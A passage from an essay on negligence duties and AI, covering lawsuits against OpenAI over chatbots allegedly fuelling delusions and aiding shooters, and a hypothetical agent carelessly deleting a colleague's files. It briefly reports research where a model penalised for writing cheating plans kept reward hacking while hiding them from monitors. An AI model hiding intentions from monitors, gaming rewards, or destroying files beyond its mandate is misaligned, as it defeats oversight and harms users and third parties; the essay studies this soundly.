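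Her main difficulty is the kind of harm she suffered. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* that her harm appears purely emotional, and that negligence law compensates emotional distress without physical injury only in a narrow range of cases. He thinks a claim for negligent defamation might do better, but she had not made one. Robert Tauler, an outside lawyer, calls the causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). The claimant whom OpenAI could most easily have identified may therefore lose for reasons unrelated to foreseeability.

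OpenAI publicly addressed the account but not whether it owed a duty. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI suspended the account on April 8, the day it says it was "first informed of the situation." That seems to conflict with Doe's email in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's coming release from custody. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. His temporary order did not settle whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out a separate problem with the order, which is that the user was not a party to the case and could not argue for his own right to free speech.

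### Suzanne Adams and her son

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut home they shared, and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, is suing OpenAI in a California state court over her death, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, is suing the company in federal court over his.

Both estates allege that GPT-4o confirmed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs over several months. Lyons alleges that the chatbot convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, and that OpenAI knew the risks to mentally ill users but rushed or ignored its own safety procedures. This alleged knowledge of a general danger is much less specific than what Doe alleges, which is that she had written to the company and named her stalker.

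Adams may not need anything so specific. Her estate complains about how the chatbot behaved, so the ordinary rule about creating risks applies. A careful designer could expect that a paranoid man may harm the people he lives with if he is told his suspicions are correct. That would make Adams foreseeable, just as a cyclist at a crossing is, even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of her.

A claim that OpenAI should have warned Adams would be harder to make. Her son, Soelberg, allegedly discussed her with ChatGPT, but unlike a therapist, who hears what a patient says, OpenAI has no employee reading most conversations. Whether OpenAI should have known about Adams depends on how closely a careful company would monitor its users, and courts have hardly begun to consider that question.

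The latest ruling came on April 13, 2026, when Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reason that the risk OpenAI knew or should have known about "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg as for Adams. This resembles Cardozo's point that carelessness towards one person need not be carelessness towards another. But Seeborg was only deciding whether one case would resolve the other, and he did not rule on duty. The mother's case was by then part of a coordinated group of chatbot lawsuits in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

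### The shooting at Florida State University

The widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him.

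That answer works well against a complaint that OpenAI stayed silent, but less well against the allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman. Under *McCain*, the widow can argue that a company creates a zone of risk by supplying a chatbot that will help people plan shootings, and that the zone includes anyone on a campus. OpenAI would not need to have known about this gunman, just as Florida Power did not need to know about McCain.

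Much then depends on what kind of help the chatbot gave. Telling someone when a building is busiest is harmless nearly every time, and a careful company might well allow it. The same would not be true of advice on killing more people before the police arrive. The widow also has to overcome OpenAI's free speech defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the filing in which she disputes it. The motion to dismiss is pending.

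### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself.

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. She opened a second account. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 suits in total. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold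 for telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told them.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule for therapists and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist." The rule for therapists therefore doesn't cover the company automatically, but the company's relationship with a user might still create a similar duty, because the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on a relationship rather than a license. Therapists had objected in that case that they could not reliably predict violence. That objection has less force here if two reviewers really did conclude that Van Rootselaar was dangerous.

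*Thompson* is a more serious obstacle, since the reported allegations don't include a threat against any particular person. But the court in *Thompson* was mainly considering warnings that would have given local parents little to act on. The plaintiffs here wanted OpenAI to give the police the potential killer's name. Police can visit her without knowing whom she might kill, so the lack of an identifiable victim is a poor reason not to report her.

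The number of false alarms would be a better reason. Suppose reviewers find 2,000 accounts a year as worrying as hers, and one of those users will go on to kill. Reporting them all would send the police to 1,999 people who would have hurt nobody. That might justify a high threshold for reporting, but the choice of threshold is normally a question of breach rather than duty. A judge could accept that OpenAI owed a duty and leave a jury to decide whether its threshold was reasonable.

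OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Volokh lists many rulings that support this, in which courts rejected negligence claims over films, songs and games that had allegedly inspired violence. It is fairly easy to find a duty not to encourage a killer, but punishing OpenAI for what ChatGPT wrote raises a free speech problem. Holding OpenAI liable for failing to call the police raises much less of one, but it is doubtful that the company had a duty to call.

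Both complaints are likely to matter in this case. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. She called ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar "a central issue" but did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. *Mother Jones* has reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm that, the plaintiffs will rely less on *Tarasoff*.

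The court may also decide that California is the wrong place for the case. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes the company's earlier argument that British Columbia's courts are better suited to it. Canadian law could be harder on the plaintiffs, since in *Rankin*, the stolen-car case, Canada's supreme court wanted evidence that a theft was likely to lead to someone's injury. OpenAI's own reviewers might supply such evidence here.

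### Is negligence the right law for AI developers?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who argued that negligence does not require a duty to the particular victim, defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in June 2026. Many scholars prefer strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. Ramakrishnan objects that this could discourage companies from releasing models whose benefits go largely to other people. Negligence also covers dangers that product law may miss, such as a company's careless internal use of a model or its failure to stop thieves from copying one.

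He admits that negligence law leaves gaps. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because the law rarely imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. He proposes that developers should have to take care not to release systems that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty might help Doe if a court thought writing the reports was close enough to defamation or harassment.

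His other proposal is to let a jury infer from a chatbot's behavior alone that its developer was careless. His example, which matches the allegations in the Adams case, is a chatbot that tells a plainly psychotic man that his mother is plotting to kill him. He expects plaintiffs in such cases to reach juries anyway, and cites a Florida judge's refusal in 2025 to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But that case was about harm to a user, so it did not test what a company owes to strangers.

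Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate dangers or disclose what they find, a problem he considers incurable. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the most damaging allegation is that employees read the conversations and understood them. The plaintiffs would have a much weaker case against a company that never looked. Negligence law does, in principle, cover what a company should have known, but it is much easier to prove that someone ignored a warning than that a careful company would have found one. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check developers' safety work before harm occurs, and this seems right whatever courts decide about duty.

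He mostly leaves aside who wronged whom, partly because preventing something like a biological catastrophe may matter far more than justice between two litigants. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, disagree that one body of law should cover most AI harms. They would use negligence for some, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others.

### Laws that do not ask who was foreseeable

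The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless or could have foreseen harm to them. The covered harms include death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. A company's liability does not shrink when someone else, such as a violent user, also contributed to the harm.

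The directive omits Cardozo's requirement that the injured person be foreseeable, but the foreseeability of a product's uses and defects still matters. To decide whether a product was defective, a court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A company can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense in some circumstances.

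It is also unclear how far the directive covers what chatbots write, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's top court ruled against a reader who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could make the same argument about a chatbot's bad advice. A claimant could answer that software is malfunctioning if it reliably encourages delusions, which seems to describe what Adams's estate alleges better than "bad advice" does.

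In the United States, product liability can already protect strangers. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a car allegedly broke down and hit another one. But Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

New legislation mostly focuses on users. A California statute lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and bills in Michigan and Florida would let minors or their guardians sue. Another California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't create a duty to anyone.

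A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, proposed making developers of advanced models liable to injured non-users when a model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The injured person would not have to show that the developer was careless. But the bill applied only if the user neither intended nor could have anticipated the model's conduct. It would therefore suit a case in which an AI agent hacks a hospital while doing an innocent task, but would probably do little for the family of someone killed by a user who had asked a chatbot for help.

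## Should an AI's duty not to harm cover only people it can foresee?

The lawsuits against OpenAI are about what a company owes, but a developer also has to decide what the AI itself should try not to do. That decision raises the same dispute between Cardozo and Andrews. The answer depends on what the duty is for. An AI needs a duty to guide its choices, but people also need a standard for judging those choices afterwards, when they decide whether to retrain the system, who should repair the damage and how much blame to assign.

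An agent cannot take into account a risk it cannot perceive, so following Cardozo's rule or Andrews's would lead it to nearly the same choices. The rules differ mainly in how they judge a choice once the harm is known.

### The deleted folder

Suppose Maya, who manages a small design firm, asks an AI agent to free up space on the firm's rented server. The agent finds a folder of hers from 2019. It checks that the files are hers, searches the firm's programs for anything that uses them, gets her permission and deletes the folder. The next morning, a clinic's booking system stops working. Because of an earlier mistake by the hosting company, one of the apparently leftover files in Maya's folder was really the clinic's appointment book. The agent couldn't have known this from the file's name or its scrambled contents. The clinic loses a day's bookings, which costs it $8,000.

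Now suppose the folder belongs to Maya's colleague Tom. It has his name on it and contains drawings he still needs, and the agent deletes it without asking anyone. Tom loses a week's work. The clinic's appointment book was also in the folder, so the clinic goes offline as before. If the agent had taken proper care of Tom's files, the clinic would have stayed online.

A developer could hold the agent to any of these rules:

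- Cardozo's rule: take reasonable care towards the people whom a careful agent would see it might harm.
- Andrews's rule: take reasonable care, and answer to everyone harmed by a failure to do so, within the limits of proximate cause.
- The no-harm rule: do not cause any harm at all, foreseeable or not.

| | Cardozo's rule | Andrews's rule | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful deletion, clinic goes offline | No breach | No breach | Breach |
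| Careless deletion, Tom loses his drawings | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Careless deletion, clinic goes offline | No breach towards the clinic | Breach towards the clinic, unless the harm is too remote | Breach |

Cardozo and Andrews disagree only about the clinic's complaint after the careless deletion. Andrews would still have to ask whether the harm was too remote, and the hosting company's mistake counts against the clinic, much as the stranger's fireworks counted against Palsgraf. But he judged her claim by what one would expect an explosion to cause once it had happened. Anyone would expect a clinic to have trouble after losing its appointment book, so the clinic probably has the stronger argument on remoteness.

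### Before the agent deletes anything

Under both judges' rules, the agent may delete Maya's folder and should leave Tom's alone. The clinic does not affect either choice, because the agent does not know the clinic is involved.

The no-harm rule is useless at this stage because the agent cannot tell which of the thousands of folders contains a clinic's appointment book. It could try to obey by never deleting anything, but then the server might fill up and crash the firm's website, which is also a harm.

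Defenders of a narrow duty often argue that an agent can actually follow it. This is a good argument against the no-harm rule but a poor one against Andrews, because an agent can keep a duty to everyone by being careful with Tom's files, just as the man in Slavny's example can keep a duty to everyone alive by not pressing a button.

However, whether the clinic is foreseeable depends on how we describe it. The agent had no reason to think of a clinic, but it might have had reason to think of "whoever else has data in this folder." If misplaced files are common enough, those people are a foreseeable group, and both judges would expect some precaution. For example, the agent could move the folder to a recycling bin for 30 days, so that the clinic could get its appointments back after a phone call.

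### After the clinic has gone offline

Blame is the easiest of the later questions. The agent was equally careless with Tom's folder whether or not the clinic's file was in it. If Maya is deciding whether to trust the agent with the server again, she can judge almost entirely by what it did to Tom's files, and she should be just as worried if Tom happened to have copies. The argument that a narrow duty does not punish bad luck is right about this. But it weakens Andrews's position less than it seems to, because his rule never holds a careful agent responsible for bad luck and only makes a careless agent responsible for more of the harm it causes.

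Training is harder, because how people judge an AI's past choices can shape its later ones. A guard at East New York station could read the verdict and disagree with it. But when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they score its actions and adjust it to make high-scoring actions more likely, so the model tends to act on whatever rule they use for scoring.

Suppose an AI agent can erase a folder or keep it in the bin for a month, which costs ten cents in storage. Over many training runs, erasing destroys a colleague's work once in 1,000 times, at an average loss of $50, and a stranger's data once in 20,000 times, at an average loss of $8,000. The average loss per deletion is therefore five cents for colleagues and 40 cents for strangers. If the agent is scored only on colleagues' losses, it learns to erase, because five cents is less than the ten cents for storage. Counting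 everybody's losses raises the average to 45 cents, so the agent learns to use the bin, which is the better policy.

Andrews's rule would not have produced that result. If nobody knows about the risk to strangers, erasing is not careless, so there is no breach. The risk shows up only in a score that counts all the harm. Once the developers have seen the pattern, however, they can tell the agent about it. Strangers with misplaced data are then a foreseeable group, and even Cardozo's rule requires the agent to use the bin instead of erasing. The no-harm rule is therefore useful for finding out what an agent ought to foresee, even though it is a bad instruction to give the agent.

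Training an agent with this score works well only with a lot of data. An agent that loses 8,000 points after one careful deletion may learn the wrong lesson, for example that asking Maya's permission leads to trouble. If the training happens on a simulated server, no clinic will go offline unless somebody thought to put one there, so the developers' own foresight limits what the agent can learn from the score.

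Critics of the narrow rule object that it does nothing to repair a stranger's loss, and they are right about the lost day. The agent has no money, so whether anyone compensates the clinic depends on the liability of Maya's firm, the hosting company and the developer. Their duties can be broader than the agent's.

The objection has much less force once the clinic calls to report the problem. The agent then knows that its deletion is still doing damage, and it can foresee that the clinic will be harmed if the file isn't restored. Even Cardozo's rule could then require the agent to help. The second Restatement (1965) similarly requires someone who discovers that his act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if he had no reason to expect the risk when he acted.

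This also fits the account in *What is a Tort?*, which treats a fact-relative right as a reason for action. The clinic's need for its appointment book was such a reason all along, but the agent could not act on it until the phone rang.

### What formal definitions ask the agent to know

Computer scientists have tried to define harm and blame precisely enough for a machine to calculate them. They make much the same distinction, with harm depending on the facts and blame on what the agent believed.

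In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) first define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome. It is 1 if the outcome would have been different without the person's act. If other things would have had to change before the act could make a difference, it is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of those changes. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is one sixth, because five other voters would have to switch before that vote could decide the result. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a responsibility of 1.

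Blame is the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given its beliefs before it acts. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the other nine not at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

By this measure, the agent is fully responsible for taking the clinic offline, because the clinic would have stayed online if the agent had left the file alone. If the agent put the chance of this at one in 20,000, its degree of blame is 0.00005. If it was 90 percent sure that Tom still needed his drawings, its degree of blame for their loss is 0.9.

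These numbers don't measure whether the act was justified. A surgeon who is certain to leave a scar gets a blame of 1 for the scar, even if the operation saves the patient's life. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) partly deals with this. It bases blame on how much the act raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with the alternatives, and reduces the blame if the alternatives were burdensome. Asking Tom takes almost no effort, so the careless agent gets little or no reduction.

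*Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action, and counts only the cases in which the person ended up worse off. In the paper's example, half of patients with a disease recover untreated. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent also survive. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have lived without it, so by this definition it harms 10 percent of patients, while the first drug harms nobody.

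To notice the difference, an agent needs a causal model, an account of what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Survival rates alone are not enough. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only maximizes expected results can make needlessly harmful choices when circumstances change.

Applied to the server after the deletion, the definition gives the expected answer. If the default is to leave the folder alone, the deletion harmed the clinic by $8,000, whatever the agent knew. Before the deletion, though, the agent has to estimate harm from its own model of the world, and if that model doesn't include the clinic, the expected harm to the clinic is zero. A better definition of harm doesn't correct this estimate, because the agent still doesn't know the clinic exists.

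Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to judging harm simply by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a scheduled clean-up would have erased the same file an hour later. The clinic would have gone offline anyway, so by that comparison the agent did little or no harm, though it plainly caused the outage. They instead define harm by whether the act actually caused an outcome that was worse for someone than a default level of well-being.

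Choosing the default requires a moral judgment. If a man buys golf clubs for a friend and then decides to keep them, the friend is worse off than he might have been, but most people would not say the friend has been harmed, because the default is that he doesn't own the clubs. The clinic was entitled to its own appointment book, so losing it is a harm. If the clinic had been copying a list of public holidays from Maya's website without asking, it would be much less clear that she harmed the clinic by taking the list down. Andrews made a similar point when he said that a claimant needs a right that the careless act has injured.

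In a follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2023), Beckers and colleagues consider degrees of harm, uncertainty and harm to groups. They show that simply adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. This problem matters more as an AI's actions affect more people.

### Could an agent shrink its duty by not looking?

If an AI's duty covers only the people it foresees, it could reduce its duties by foreseeing less. For example, an agent that deletes a folder without checking whose it is would have no duty to the owner, because it never thought of that person.

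Cardozo's opinion contains a good reply. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," and he judged what was reasonable by "the eye of ordinary vigilance." The duty therefore doesn't depend on what the agent happened to notice. Tom's name was on the folder and a careful agent would have read it, so the agent owed Tom care. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame also allows for this. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects, one can assess blame using either the beliefs the doctor had or the beliefs the doctor should have had.

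The reply requires a definition of ordinary vigilance for an AI. Copying the human standard would be too lenient in some ways. Suppose a wider search for misplaced data would prevent an average of 20 cents of harm per deletion. A human administrator whose search would take an hour and cost $50 can reasonably skip it, but an agent that can do the search for five cents should do it. Andrews noted that even "infancy" and "insanity" do not lessen responsibility in negligence, so courts have long held people to a standard they find hard to meet. Courts have been more reluctant to require better than ordinary care, but if an agent can read a million lines of code in a minute, ordinary care surely includes reading some of that code.

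Even a sensible standard leaves the agent some incentive to stop looking. Once it has searched as much as a careful agent would, finding the clinic's file would give it a duty to the clinic and perhaps an afternoon's extra work, while stopping would leave it owing the clinic nothing. Andrews's rule has the same weakness, since an agent that has been careful so far breaches no duty by stopping there. His rule does better only when the agent has already been careless, because it must then answer for harm to the clinic whether or not it looked. The no-harm rule gives the agent a reason to keep looking for as long as the search is worth the effort, which is another reason for developers to keep track of unforeseen harm.

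Developers could also create the problem by accident if they treat the reasoning that many AI models write out before acting as a record of what the model foresaw. Suppose graders penalize the agent for harm to Tom only when it wrote something like "these may be Tom's files." Training would then favor agents that do not write such things. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it could learn to keep cheating while leaving the plans out. Graders can avoid rewarding such omissions by asking what a careful agent would have noticed.

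On balance, it seems reasonable for an AI's own duty to cover only the people a careful AI would foresee. But people outside the AI have to set the standard of care, and they have to keep counting the harm to everyone else, because otherwise the standard would never improve.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and neither limits concern for others to identifiable people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to take account of harm to third parties, society and non-human beings, as well as to users. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. The comparison suits a duty to people under a general description, because a builder who follows the fire code protects whoever is in the building during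 a fire.

Anthropic wants Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits. Several of the factors it lists depend on what Claude has reason to believe, including how probable the harm is and whether someone deceived Claude into causing it. Other factors are how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects. Anthropic also lists whether Claude is the "proximate cause," but uses the phrase more narrowly than lawyers do, to distinguish harm Claude causes directly from harm done by a person it helped.

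On this approach, the agent gives a stranger weight in proportion to the evidence of a risk to him. The clinic would get almost no weight when the agent deletes Maya's folder, and Tom would get a lot. Two other parts of the document would make the agent more careful with Tom's folder. Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to, which is a reason to move files that might matter to the recycling bin instead of permanently deleting them. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody explicitly requested, which applies here because Maya asked for more space but the agent chose the folder.

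Anthropic also sets limits on vigilance. It does not want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of "possible but highly unlikely harms," or to ask more questions than a simple task needs, and it warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Cardozo would probably have agreed with these limits, since he did not want guards to treat every parcel as a bomb.

Anthropic says that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, so it does more than advise Claude when it makes a choice. But the weighing it describes takes place before Claude acts. It gives much less guidance on what an agent owes the clinic after a careless deletion, which is the question Cardozo and Andrews disagree about.

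OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, is closer to the language of negligence law. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The phrase "foreseeable consequences" limits kinds of harm without mentioning kinds of victim, so it resembles Goodhart's position more than Cardozo's. It also leaves open whether the test is what the model foresaw or what it should have foreseen.

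OpenAI wants its models to do more than read instructions literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in the details of a task themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) warns of a case like the deleted folder, in which an assistant told to clean up a user's desktop deletes all the files. In another of its examples, the assistant spreads false and damaging information about someone outside the conversation, and social media amplifies it.

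Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle about controlling side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. The user level is an odd place for a protection that partly benefits other people, since Maya can accept a risk to her own files but not to Tom's. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but its practical effect may be small. The firmest prohibitions have not changed, and Mowshowitz reports an AI model's assessment that users could already do much the same.

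Two additions make it harder for a model to escape its duties. At the root level, it must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent could dismiss the clinic as part of an exercise, which would shrink its duty as much as not looking would. A model also should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, for example by having another agent delete Tom's folder. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

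### An agent that obeys the law

Developers could train AI agents to obey existing law instead of writing their own rules about harm. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. Older proposals mostly involved translating a few laws into computer code. Current models can read and apply laws written in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues think agents could follow a broad range of them. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, and argue that it can do so without making the agents legal persons with rights of their own.

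Their main examples come from constitutional and criminal law, where it is often fairly clear what the law forbids. Negligence looks like a worse fit, partly because "take reasonable care" is vague, so an agent would need to know a good deal about how careful people behave. American states also disagree about who is owed that care, but this matters much less because the disagreement is mostly about who can recover damages afterwards. Kansas requires a foreseeable plaintiff and Wisconsin recognizes a duty to the whole world, but a law-following agent would leave Tom's folder alone in both states.

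## What if an AI can foresee harm to almost everyone?

If an AI owes care only to people it should foresee harming, its duty is fairly small when it deletes a folder but much larger when one decision affects a billion people, because it should then foresee harm to almost everyone.

Suppose an AI runs a navigation service with a billion users and is considering a new way of choosing routes. The change would save each user an hour a year, but it would also send them down slightly more dangerous roads, raising each user's risk of dying in a crash that year by one in 100 million. Across a billion users, that is ten expected deaths. If the crashes are independent, the chance that the change kills nobody is about one in 22,000.

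The AI can be almost certain that the new routes will kill someone, and even more certain, for any given user, that they won't kill that user. The ten are statistical victims, meaning that the change will predictably kill about that many people but nobody can identify them beforehand. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that the philosopher Johann Frick distinguishes cases where "we know that someone will die" from cases where "there is someone whom we know will die."

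Neither opinion in *Palsgraf* lets the AI ignore users just because it can't name them, since they all belong to a group in foreseeable danger.

The AI could still overlook the ten deaths if it considers one user at a time. A taxi driver who takes a slightly riskier short cut will almost certainly never kill anyone by doing so, and can sensibly ignore the added risk. But an AI that chooses a route for one user will choose it for everyone in the same position, so even its smallest choices work like policies.

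### The argument for doing almost nothing

If an AI must never cause a foreseeable death, it has to reject the new routes. Such a strict rule would forbid a great deal else. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that even much milder views about harm, which many philosophers hold, imply that people should do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd, so anyone who holds those views has to give something up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

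1. Almost everything people do causes many distant harms and many distant benefits.
2. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm to happen.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. Providing a benefit is not much better, if at all, than letting someone get it another way.
5. People who don't know what an act will cause should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
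6. The distant effects of an act matter more, in total, than the effects anyone can foresee.
7. So people should, as far as possible, let things happen instead of making them happen.

Premise 1 depends on how easily a small delay can change who is conceived. A drive to the supermarket holds up other cars for a moment. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. The trip can therefore lead to the birth of a different person, who will affect other births in turn. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in 100 will be in a fatal accident. Over many generations, the trip may cause a large number of deaths and prevent about as many.

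Premise 3 explains why most people think it is wrong to run over someone on a narrow path to reach five drowning people. An example supporting premise 4 involves a vial of medicine that one person could use to save one life, or leave for somebody else who could use it to save five. If saving people oneself mattered much more than letting others save them, it might be right to use the medicine to save the one, but it plainly isn't.

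Some made-up scores show how the premises combine. Suppose driving to the shop will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100, while staying at home will allow 100 deaths and allow 100 people to survive. If each death a person causes counts as −2, each death he allows as −1, and each life he saves or allows others to save as +1, then driving scores −100 and staying at home scores 0, and the benefit of buying milk is too small to make up the difference.

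MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the person who rolls gets a dollar. Most people would refuse to roll, even though the dice are about as likely to save a life as to end one.

### Ways out of paralysis

One reply comes from the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks people should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that nobody can draw a sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. If only effects that were certain to happen counted as foreseeable, people would be free to endanger others recklessly. A fixed probability threshold doesn't work either. Suppose people may ignore any harm with a chance below one in a million, and a man is about to press a button with slightly less than that chance of killing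 one person. If he then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead, he obviously has to think again.

Others reply that the driver doesn't do the distant harm, because it comes about through other people's choices or through a long and obscure chain of causes. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the examples of an arms dealer who sells to a brutal dictator and someone who presses a button on a magician's box, whose unknown machinery then kills a member of the audience. Both people do harm. But they know what will follow and the driver doesn't, which may be why they seem much more clearly in the wrong.

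Keeping still can also do harm. In one of the paper's examples, an earthquake throws someone on top of another person, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. For this reason, MacAskill and Mogensen are not totally confident that their argument recommends immobility, though they expect it to recommend something nearly as bad. Similarly, an AI system that controls hospital ventilators would do harm by switching itself off.

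The most promising reply is based on each person's risk as judged before the act. Nobody has reason to think that a trip to the supermarket makes any particular future person more likely to die. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes that when behavior raises nobody's risk, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The reasons against driving and against staying at home are then roughly equal, so wanting milk can be enough reason to drive.

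An example in *The Application Matters* (2026) makes this more plausible. A man has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun, but may switch to one with seven chambers. Each gun holds one bullet, so switching lowers his risk from one in six to one in seven. If the two guns' results are independent, there is a 6 in 42 chance that switching saves him when he would have died, and a 5 in 42 chance that it kills him when he would have lived. Under a rule that counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, the harm of switching outweighs the benefit by 10 to 6, so he should keep the more dangerous gun. That can't be right, since switching improves his chances.

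MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar reply, using an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance would make everyone safer. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it.

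Many people will agree, but perhaps because of what happens later. When the ambulance is speeding toward a pedestrian, she is almost certain to die, and the AI can see her. A rule against raising people's risk could forbid the AI to hit her at that point, even if it allowed the purchase. But if the enchanted dice are equally likely to kill or save anybody, rolling them raises nobody's risk, so Unruh's proposal seems to let people roll them for a dollar. That result is uncomfortable, but much less so than having to sit still forever.

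The proposal does not allow the AI to use the new routes, because they raise every user's risk of dying. It lets the AI ignore distant effects that nobody has evidence about, but not the ten deaths that the AI can predict.

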